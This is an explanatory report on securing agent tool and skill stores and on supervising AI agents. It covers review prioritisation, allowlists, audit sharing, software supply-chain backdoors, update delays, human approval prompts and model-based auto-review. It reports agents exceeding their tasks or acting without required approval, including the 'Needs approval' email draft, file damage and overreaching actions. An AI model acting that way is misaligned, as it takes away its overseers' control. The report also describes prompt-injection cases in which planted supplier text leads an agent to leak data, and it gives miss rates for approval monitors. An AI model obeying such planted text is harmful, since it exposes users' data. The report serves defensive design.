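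Reach may be less concentrated among agent tools than among software packages. A package gains much of its reach because other packages install it automatically, whereas users mostly choose tools and skills one by one. A store should therefore check its own installation counts before deciding how many items to review closely.

### Whether popularity is a good guide

Popularity indicates how many people a bad tool could harm, but it is a poor guide to whether the tool is bad. Guo and colleagues found that the share of ClawHub skills needing human review stayed between about 20% and 35% across download ranks. They conclude that popular skills are as risky as obscure ones, but they audited only the 2,500 most-downloaded skills, so the obscure ones could still be worse.

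If the risk really is the same at every popularity rank, there is reason to review popular skills first, because a flaw in a skill with 10,000 users exposes 100 times as many people as the same flaw in a skill with 100 users. The finding also counts against treating popularity as a substitute for review.

Developers of popular packages often don't review their own code thoroughly either. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined recent updates to the 1,000 most-downloaded packages in each of four stores, including npm and PyPI. All the code in those updates had been reviewed for only 9% of the packages.

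Download counts can also miss important items. Tsakpinis and colleagues compared PyPI downloads with PageRank, which gives a package a high score if other high-scoring packages depend on it. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical order. Automated downloads also distort the counts. In the npm simulation, the best way to choose packages combined downloads with how often a package lay on the paths between other packages.

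The number of agents with access to a tool is probably a better measure of its reach than downloads. When reviewers look at combinations, a rarely installed tool that sends email may matter a great deal if nearly everyone who has it also has a tool that reads private files.

### A small reviewed tier

Mozilla concluded in 2019 that it could guarantee human review for only a small number of Firefox extensions, and created a tier called Recommended Extensions. Mozilla's *Openness and security* (2020) reported that people reviewed every version of the 100 or so extensions in the tier before publication. The whole store had more than 20,000 extensions and received over 20,000 new versions a month.

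Mozilla's *Recommended extensions* describes the current procedure. Anyone can nominate an extension by email. Curators judge whether it works well, is easy to use, is safe and would interest an international audience. Security staff then do a full technical review of the extension and of every new version. Developers may wait up to two weeks and can't pay for a place.

Adding an extension to the list therefore commits Mozilla to reviewing its future versions. If the developer releases an update every month, reviewers have 12 more versions to read each year. Mozilla intends the list to stay "fairly fixed", which keeps the review work from growing as the store grows.

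In 2020, the store put a warning on the page of every extension outside the tier. Some developers complained that the warning discouraged users and asked for a way to request a review. Their complaint was reasonable, because a good new extension could carry the warning only because Mozilla lacked reviewers.

A tier limits how much reviewers have to read, but users can still install tools from outside it. Reviewers of agent tools could therefore check every pair inside the tier and still miss the contract leak if the file reader was in the tier and the web client was not.

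### An allowlist with a fixed size

A company can close that gap with an allowlist that blocks every unapproved tool. If the list has m tools, the company's agents can form at most m(m−1) ordered pairs, however large the store grows. The next table assumes that a person spends ten minutes on each unordered pair.

| Approved tools | Ordered pairs | Unordered pairs | Time to review all pairs | Time to add one tool |
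|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 190 | 32 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 40 | 1,560 | 780 | 130 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 825 hours | 17 hours |
| 200 | 39,800 | 19,900 | 3,317 hours | 33 hours |

Reviewing all pairs of 40 tools would take one person less than a month, compared with 335,500 reviewer-years for all the skills on ClawHub. Even the 9,880 sets of three would take one reviewer less than a year. The file reader and the web client would probably both be on the list, so the reviewer would have to consider them together. The company could then approve a web client that connects only to known suppliers.

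The limit works only if the company keeps to it as the store grows. If it always approves 1% of the store, the number of pairs quadruples each time the store doubles. Requiring employees to give up one tool for each new one keeps that number constant, though the company must still check each replacement against the other tools.

Separate allowlists reduce the work further. Four teams with ten different tools each have 180 pairs to review in total, while one shared list of the same 40 tools has 780. This saving depends on keeping the teams' agents apart. If one team's agent can read files that another team's agent has written, the company also has to consider combinations across the lists.

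### Trusting a publisher

A store or company can also approve a publisher instead of reading each item. Confirming the publisher's identity is not enough, since an identified publisher can still write harmful or careless code. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that vetting npm's maintainers could include security training and stronger account protection, such as two-factor authentication.

Mozilla's cargo-vet, a program that checks whether someone trusted has reviewed a project's Rust packages, lets a developer approve a package's releases by a named publisher without anyone reading them. According to Mozilla's *Trusting Publishers*, each approval must have an expiry date so that somebody reconsiders it periodically. Misjudging one publisher can let in every release the approval covers until it expires.

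### Sharing audits between organisations

The main purpose of cargo-vet is to let organisations reuse one another's code audits. According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, setup takes about five minutes, because the program exempts all the packages a project already uses. From then on, cargo-vet rejects any new package or version that a trusted organisation hasn't audited. The developer can import another organisation's audits or read the code. If someone has already audited a different version, the developer only needs to read the changes. The project stores the resulting audit with its own code, where others can find and import it.

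Audits certify limited claims. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines one standard for code that is safe to run on a developer's machine and another for code that is safe to use in a finished product. Neither requires the auditor to check all of a package's logic.

Sharing audits can save a lot of reading. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, importing Mozilla's audits reduces one review from 2,033 lines to 17 and eliminates another of 1,000 lines. Line count is only a rough guide to the work, however. *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies*, Legoktm's notes from a 2024 conference session, describes one complicated package that took longer to audit than packages ten times its size.

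AI is making thorough audits easier. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents carried out 22 audits of 19 Rust packages and confirmed 269 distinct faults. Most were programming errors rather than signs of malicious intent, but an organisation could share such findings in the same way.

The savings from sharing audits depend on how many packages organisations have in common. Mozilla's *Motivation* reports 406 packages for Firefox, 357 for the Rust compiler and 310 for wasmtime, a program that runs code in isolation. All three projects use 107 of the same packages, and each shares about half of its packages with at least one of the others. If the projects worked separately, they would need 1,073 audits. Auditing each shared package only once would reduce that to about 750, ignoring differences between versions.

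Sharing reviews between companies saves less work when reviewers judge pairs of tools rather than single tools. Suppose two companies each approve 40 tools and have 20 in common. Each can use half of the other's single-tool reviews, but only 190 of its 780 pair reviews, or about 24%. Companies would gain more from sharing if they agreed on a common set of tools.

Several large projects use cargo-vet. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) says that the company began sharing audits because its projects were reviewing the same packages separately, and also mentions a backlog. ChromiumOS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop system, advises developers to ask for help when a change adds about 10,000 or more lines to audit, and may grant temporary exemptions so work can continue.

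Exemptions can last a long time. In April 2026, Mozilla's settings for Firefox imported audits from five sources and still exempted about 100 package versions. An exempted package may still have been partly reviewed. According to a note on one exemption, someone audited the script that builds the package. Developers can also audit the changes made since an exempted version, which offers some protection against new attacks even if nobody has read the original code.

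### When trusted items fail

The attack on xz, a widely used data compression program, is the strongest warning against relying on reputation. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years as a diligent contributor and became a maintainer. The Intercept (2024) reports that this role let Tan add code without anyone else's approval. Tan then added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers through the remote-login program SSH.

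Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its reach made it a valuable target, and any sensible ranking would have put it near the top for review. But approving xz on the strength of its publisher would have let the backdoor through. Tan had spent two years earning a good reputation as a contributor. In a survey of Rust developers for *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), 51% named contributors' reputation as a factor in reviewing dependencies, more than named any other factor.

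Reading the public source code would not have been enough either, because part of the backdoor was only in the release files that people downloaded, as Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Reviewers therefore need to examine the files that users will install. cargo-vet helps by giving auditors the published package, which may differ from the code in the project's public repository.

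*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several people to review each release and testing it in isolation. This should make it harder for one trusted person to release a harmful change unnoticed, but Tsakpinis and colleagues found that 311 (42.6%) of the 730 high-impact PyPI packages had a single maintainer. A store that prioritizes such a package may need to supply the second reviewer itself.

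Badges can mislead users, since some browser extensions have become harmful through updates after earning one. Mozilla reviews every new version of a Recommended extension, so its badge is more informative than one based on a single inspection.

Items outside the reviewed tier remain a risk. Mozilla's tier covered only about 0.5% of its extensions in 2020, and an attacker who knows where close review stops can publish just below that point. A store can discourage this by also reviewing a random sample of the remaining items. If it spends 10% of its review hours on the sample, it loses little coverage of popular items and can find out whether the rest are getting worse.

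## Reviewing changes after an item is listed

A reviewer's verdict applies only to the version they examined. Browsers usually update extensions automatically, and many software projects use bots that fetch new package versions, so a harmful update can reach people who chose a harmless item years earlier. A verdict on a pair of tools expires when either tool changes. If an update adds an upload function to the file reader in the contract example, the file reader can leak a contract without any web client.

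### Four ways an item can change

An item's owner can publish a new version, or sell the item to someone who does. Someone who steals the owner's account can also publish one. An item can also change without a new version if it fetches content from elsewhere each time it runs.

| Kind of change | Case | Exposed | Time from harmful version to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, same owner | Clean Master and four other browser extensions | 300,000 users | About a year and a half |
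| New owner | Over 30 WordPress plugins | 400,000 installations | Eight months |
| Stolen account | Cyberhaven's Chrome extension | Up to about 400,000 users | About 23 hours |

A group known as ShadyPanda published the five extensions in the first row. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that they worked normally until an update in mid-2024, after which they downloaded new code every hour and sent out users' browsing histories. The 4.3 million users in the title include those affected by a separate spyware operation. Clean Master had earned "Featured" and "Verified" badges, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), and the extensions stayed available until around December 2025.

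The WordPress plugins, which add features to websites, were sold in early 2025 for a six-figure sum. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor in All of Them* reports that the buyer's first change, on August 8, 2025, planted a backdoor that did nothing until April 5, 2026, and that WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins on April 7. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports 400,000 installations in total, which probably counts some websites more than once. For plugins with at least 10,000 users, WordPress.org confirms that the current owner agreed to a transfer, but it does not vet the buyer, according to mysites.guru.

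On December 24, 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, which sells software that protects company data, followed a phishing email to a genuine Google page and unknowingly gave a malicious app access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker uploaded a version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension that stole login data, and it passed the store's security review, according to Cyberhaven (2024). In *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, the company's chief executive, Ting (2024), reports that the code became active at 1:32 a.m. UTC on December 25. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it at 11:54 p.m. that day and removed the version within an hour, but the code remained active until 2:50 a.m. on December 26.

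RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* reports that about 400,000 users received the update. This is probably an upper limit, since Ting says only browsers that updated during those hours were affected. The same campaign reached at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025).

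One stolen account can also lead to others. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole credentials from developers who installed infected npm packages, then used those credentials to infect more packages. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages by September 16. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub, which owns npm, reported removing more than 500.

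Agent skills can change in the same ways. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless test skill whose outside content changed after review. The skill reached about 26,000 agents in June 2026, according to the security firm that made it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on skills that began stealing credentials some time after listing, including one family with 1.7 million installations.

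Changes to remote content are the hardest of these to review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when a skill's script downloads the newest version of a package on each run, the harmful code may not exist anywhere at the time of the review.

### How much work updates create

Suppose a company has 50 tools and each changes twice a month. Reviewers must then examine 100 new versions a month. They must also check each new version with the other 49 tools in both orders, which makes 98 ordered pairs per update and 9,800 per month.

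At SCAN-MCP's price per pair, a model could do the pair checks for about $4. At ten minutes per pair, people would need about 1,600 hours a month to do them, which would take 11 full-time reviewers. The 100 single-item reviews would take 17 hours. Judging both orders of a pair together would halve the work, but the company would still need five or six people.

The $4 does not cover longer chains. Examining all chains of up to four tools in a 50-tool installation would cost an estimated $87, and an average tool appears in about 8% of them. Rechecking the chains that contain the updated tool after every update would therefore cost roughly $700 a month, or about $50 if the company checked only chains of up to three tools.

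Installing updates in batches saves much of this work. A pair changes four times a month, because each of its two tools changes twice. If the company installs the latest version of everything on one day each month, it checks each pair only once, so the 9,800 checks fall to 2,450. But updates, including security fixes, then wait about two weeks on average.

### Fixing the version

To install in batches, a company has to stop its tools from updating on their own. It can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so a program that has the hash of the reviewed version can refuse any other version.

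This catches a changed file no matter who changed it. It would have kept the malicious Cyberhaven version out of browsers whose administrators had pinned the extension to an earlier version. RH-ISAC recommended pinning extension versions after that attack. Many package managers offer something similar through lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package a project uses.

A fixed version also keeps its faults until somebody approves a newer one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that fixing the versions of a skill's packages would take its author almost no effort. That is true at publication, but somebody then has to keep the list up to date. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, cite earlier research in which many developers failed to update packages even after a public security warning.

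Hashes do not help with a web page that a skill reads, or with an MCP server that runs on its author's machines. A company that wants a fixed version of such a server must run its own copy, if the author allows it.

### Reading only what changed

If a company keeps a copy of the version it reviewed, reviewers can compare the next version with it and read only the changes. SecurityWeek describes a Chrome extension whose July 2026 version was clean. About two weeks later, the next version added 21 lines to one file, which a reviewer could have read in a minute or two. The new lines opened an advertising link whenever the extension updated.

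The reviewer has to compare the code itself, because an author's summary of the changes may be false. The buyer's summary of the version that planted the WordPress backdoor mentioned only a compatibility check.

Some harmful code never appears in the files. QuickLens, an extension for searching by image, received its harmful code from an outside server while it was running, according to The Hacker News (2026). Comparing the new version with the old one would still have shown that the new version contacted a server every five minutes. That is a good reason to hold an update, even if nobody can tell what the server will send.

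Reviewers can compare a tool's capability labels before and after an update, and recheck its combinations only if the labels have changed. If one update in ten changes a label, the company with 50 tools has 980 ordered pairs to recheck each month, which would take a person about 163 hours. This shortcut depends on detailed labels. For example, a web client that used to contact only approved addresses and now contacts any address would keep the label "sends data out", even though it had become much more dangerous.

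Reading the differences between versions delays a security fix until a reviewer is free, but a small fix takes little time to read. Like cargo-vet users, Fedora and Homebrew maintainers review changes before distributing a new version, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

### Asking again when permissions grow

The QuickLens update also requested wider permissions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. The extension had about 7,000 users when it changed owners on February 1, 2026. The harmful update followed on February 17, and the extension was no longer in the store by the time The Hacker News reported on it in March.

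Chrome turns off an extension when an update would trigger a new permission warning, and leaves it off until the user accepts. This delays few security fixes, since most fixes need no extra access. But this rule would not have helped Cyberhaven's customers, because the attacker stole data using the broad access to web pages that the extension already had for its work protecting data.

A company could apply the same rule to agent tools by asking an administrator to approve any update that adds a capability label. The company would have to assign the labels itself, because most tools lack even MCP's optional annotations.

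### Waiting before installing

People often discover malicious versions of popular packages quickly. In September 2025, an attacker published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The harmful versions were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Someone who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them.

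William Woodruff argued for such waits in November 2025, in an essay that Willison (2025) recommended in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have avoided all but one of the ten. Samples like this make waiting look better than it is, because they include only attacks that have been discovered. A wait of days or weeks would not have stopped the WordPress backdoor, which was inactive for eight months.

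The obvious cost is that security fixes wait too. Nesbitt's survey of package managers shows several ways to let them through sooner.

| Software | Usual wait | How a fix can arrive sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot, GitHub's update bot | 3 days | Security updates skip the wait |
| pnpm, for JavaScript | 24 hours | The user exempts particular packages |
| VS Code, for editor extensions | 2 hours | The user updates by hand |
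| Bundler, for Ruby | Set by the user | The user sets the wait to zero |
| Hex, for Elixir | Set by the user | The wait ends if the installed version has a known fault |
| Debian's testing edition | 2 to 10 days | Urgent updates wait less |

Moura describes the pnpm default in *Protecting your Node.js project against supply-chain attacks*. Even a two-hour delay before installing a new version can be enough to avoid an attack. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that in 2026 an attacker's version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension from a verified publisher, was available for only 18 minutes.

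An exemption for security fixes works only if the software can identify those fixes. If an author fixes a fault without announcing it, the fix is delayed like any other update. Relying on the author's description would be worse, because an attacker could get a harmful version exempted by calling it an urgent fix.

Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) turned on a wait in the ten months after GitHub introduced the option in July 2025. Where the researchers could identify a project's motive, it was usually security, and warnings from automated code checkers prompted many of the decisions. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026), which will probably protect more projects than years of advice to turn it on would.

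### Who looks during the wait

Waiting to install an update is safer only if somebody examines the update in the meantime. Suppose people notice a harmful update two days after the first users install it. If a few people install it immediately and everyone else waits seven days, those who wait are safe. But if everyone waits seven days, nobody notices the problem until day nine, and anyone who installs the update before then gets the harmful version.

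In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait to update are relying on others to get hacked first. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) adds that past detection times may not hold once waiting becomes normal. In a discussion of *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, defenders of cooldowns replied that early users are not the ones who find attacks. Security scanners can examine a package as soon as it is published, and a maintainer may notice a release that nobody on the project made.

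The defenders are right about attacks that a scanner or a maintainer can recognise. If a scanner detects an attack within two days of publication, everyone can wait seven days and avoid it. The objection still applies to attacks that are discovered only through their effects on users, and published lists of incidents rarely distinguish between the two kinds.

Paterson proposes that the store hold each new version in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before release. This protects every user without requiring them to change their settings. npm introduced a very short delay of this kind in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans each new version before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes. It then publishes the version, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

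OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that five minutes is too short for the human confirmation GitHub described in April, so npm must now be blocking packages automatically. But npm could release clean packages in five minutes and hold suspicious ones for longer. The article also complains, more convincingly, that GitHub has published neither the scan's recall nor its false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the scan provides in five minutes.

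For agent tools, how much waiting helps depends on the store. A three-day wait is reasonable for a ClawHub skill, because several scanners examine it. Waiting helps much less for a skill on SkillsMP, which runs no scanners, unless outside researchers happen to examine the skill. Waiting doesn't reveal dangerous combinations in either store, since the file reader and the web client would be just as dangerous together after a month. A company can, however, use the wait to check the updated tool against its own installation.

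### Releasing in stages

A store can give an update to a few users first instead of delaying it for everyone. If Cyberhaven's bad version had gone to 1% of 400,000 users on the first day, it would have reached about 4,000 people. But with fewer users affected, people might have taken longer to notice it. Releasing a security fix this way would also leave the other 99% exposed for at least another day.

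Google Play and Apple's App Store let developers release updates gradually. This is useful against accidental faults, but an attacker who controls the developer's account can release an update to everyone at once. To limit attacks, the store itself would have to control how quickly updates are released.

npm uses the word "staged" for something different. Under staged publishing, introduced in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker who has stolen only a publishing credential can no longer release anything, which would have made it much harder for Shai-Hulud to spread. Since September, maintainers can give that approval only after the malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

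Staged publishing is optional, and it delays a fix only until a maintainer responds. It does not protect against an owner who intends harm, such as the buyer of the WordPress plugins, who would approve the release. In June 2026, GitHub also began blocking changes from high-impact npm accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to notice a theft, but it may delay an urgent fix if the owner used the recovery code because of a lost phone.

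### Removing installed copies

If every earlier check fails, a store can stop offering the item and try to disable the copies people already have. This does not delay security fixes, because it affects only items the store has decided are harmful. Google can disable an extension in users' browsers, and Mozilla did so with the cryptocurrency miners in 2017.

Skills are harder to recall. Vercel and Microsoft removed the credential-stealing skills reported in August 2026, but TechRadar notes that people who had installed them still had to delete them by hand. A store that keeps no link to installed copies can at best publish a warning. The host application could do more by comparing its installed skills with a list of withdrawn ones each time it starts.

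Stores also do not always remove a harmful item at the same time. Save Image as Type, a Chrome extension with at least a million users, changed owners in late 2025 and began diverting sales commissions. Google removed it in March 2026, after Microsoft had reportedly removed it from the Edge store, according to 9to5Google. A store could catch some harmful items sooner by checking what other stores have removed.

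Removing an item also cannot undo what it has already done. WordPress.org sent out an update that disabled the backdoor, but mysites.guru found that the update left harmful code in another file on infected websites, and the owners had to find and delete that code themselves. Cyberhaven had to tell customers to replace passwords that the attacker might have stolen.

A recall doesn't solve the problem when an update makes two non-malicious tools dangerous together, so the company that installed both has to decide which to switch off or restrict.

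## Asking a person to approve actions

If two tools are dangerous together but a company wants to keep both, it can make the agent ask a person before doing anything risky with them. Meta relies on such supervision for agents that have all three properties in its Rule of Two. The person has to judge only the combinations that occur, and a task may use only four tools even if the agent has 50. The person can also see details that a store can't, such as which file the agent is about to send and where.

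### How the number of requests grows

The load depends on how much the agents do:

requests per day = agents × tasks per agent × calls per task × share of calls that need approval

Suppose a team runs 50 agents, and each does 20 tasks a day with 40 tool calls per task, for a total of 40,000 calls a day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt, and 33.2 seconds when the screen also explained how earlier steps had led to the request. Answering an ordinary prompt for every call would take the team 181 hours a day, the full working time of about 23 people.

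Most products ask for approval less often. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval, but a model reviewed them first and only three reached a person. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

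| Calls that need a person | Requests per day | Time with ordinary prompts | Time with detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40,000 | 181 hours | 369 hours |
| Those outside a sandbox (7.2%) | 2,880 | 13 hours | 27 hours |
| Irreversible ones (0.8%) | 320 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Those a model passes on (0.03%) | 12 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

Twice as many agents would need twice as many approvers. Approval work grows more slowly than the number of pairs of tools in a store, but the team has to do it every day.

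The agents also have to wait for answers. At 2,880 requests in an eight-hour day, one arrives every ten seconds. A developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click that often defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

### How closely people read requests

Android phones used to show an app's permissions before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory in 2011. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed.

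The requests did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory group could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this attentive minority could protect others by writing reviews. That could work for an app with thousands of users, but nobody will have already reviewed a request to send one person's contract to one address.

Repetition makes the problem worse. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent requests with little thought when the requests looked familiar. They also cite a 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

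The largest test with an agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

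Real developers might do better, because the testers were not risking their own work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

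Anthropic has published several figures on how people use Claude Code. It doesn't give the number of prompts behind the two approval rates.

| What Anthropic measured | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved | August 2026 | 97% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with under 50 sessions | February 2026 | About 20% |
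| The same, users with 750 sessions | February 2026 | Over 40% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks off | August 2026 | 25% |
| Users who had ever turned off checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | August 2026 | 62% |

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. The figures for switching approval off are more worrying, because nobody then decides on individual calls. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may be watching differently, but interrupting the agent can't recall a contract it has already sent.

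Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true share who read carefully is probably lower, since people tend to describe their own habits favourably.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

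### Ways to ask less often

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although that action was set to "Needs approval".

A company can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only before actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends setting limits and approval requirements for changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. In the example above, asking only about irreversible actions would cut the number of requests from 2,880 to 320.

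Whether an action can be undone may depend on another tool. Emptying an old file looks reversible if a backup exists, but the loss becomes permanent if the backup tool then replaces the good copy with the empty one. People also tend to be less cautious about tools that only read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, yet a web client that only fetches pages can leak a contract by putting its text in the web address it requests.

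A person can also approve a whole plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user can edit and approve the agent's intended steps before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejected plans were probably turned down because users disagreed about how to do the work, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

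The team in the example would read 1,000 plans each day instead of answering 2,880 requests. This saves time only if reading a plan takes less than about three times as long as answering a request. A plan lets the person see several tools together before the agent uses any of them. But the agent would write its plan for the price comparison before opening the supplier's page, so the planted instruction could not appear in the plan. Approving the plan protects the contract only if the host application stops the agent from adding steps later.

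A person can also approve a limited scope or budget, such as edits to one folder or payments up to a certain amount. OpenAI lets Codex users approve a type of action for the rest of a session. Its enterprise guide recommends time-limited permissions, which Michael and Roesner's findings support. Old sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to files when reopened, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app.

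The scope has to match the task as well as the amount at risk. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software. The vendor and the price may be within its limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Some scopes are much wider than they look. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any code.

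Many people prefer not to settle such questions in advance. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent in August. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond its assigned tasks.

In Yan's study, 34 participants reviewed every action individually and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another 35 first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, and they blocked only 39.6%. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but did not reliably save time overall because setting the rules also took time. Yan assigned some of the second group later, without randomisation, so part of the difference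 between the groups could come from who took part.

For the other 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent them the other ten to review, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Seeing fewer requests did not make them more careful, at least in a session this short.

### Letting a model decide routine requests

A model can also refuse requests itself. In the count from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing model refused seven of the 720 requests and approved the rest. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, and it goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

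Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The share of dangerous actions that models miss varies much more.

| System | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
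| Claude Code's auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |

The 17% comes from a sample of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, found a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios. These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Some of the misses were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without checking because users can normally reverse them.

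Suppose one in 1,000 of the team's 2,880 daily requests is dangerous. People who performed like the testers would approve about 2.5 dangerous actions a day. A model that missed 11% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones would approve about one dangerous action every three days and block about 12 harmless actions a day. A model therefore probably judges routine requests better than a tired person does. It is still not enough on its own to safeguard a large payment, and OpenAI advises against relying only on a model's judgement for actions that must never happen automatically.

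The model in auto mode also has an advantage in reviewing combinations, because it reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the model can judge the script's contents, while a person may see only its name. However, the model doesn't receive the tools' output, which keeps injected text away from it but can also prevent it from identifying where a value came from.

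In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user can confirm what they agreed to, so these are good requests to pass on to a person.

### What a request has to show

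A person who sees one call at a time may lack the information needed to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that has to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved both the email tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To notice the problem, the user would have to know what the agent put in the file and remember that the auditor should receive only the totals.

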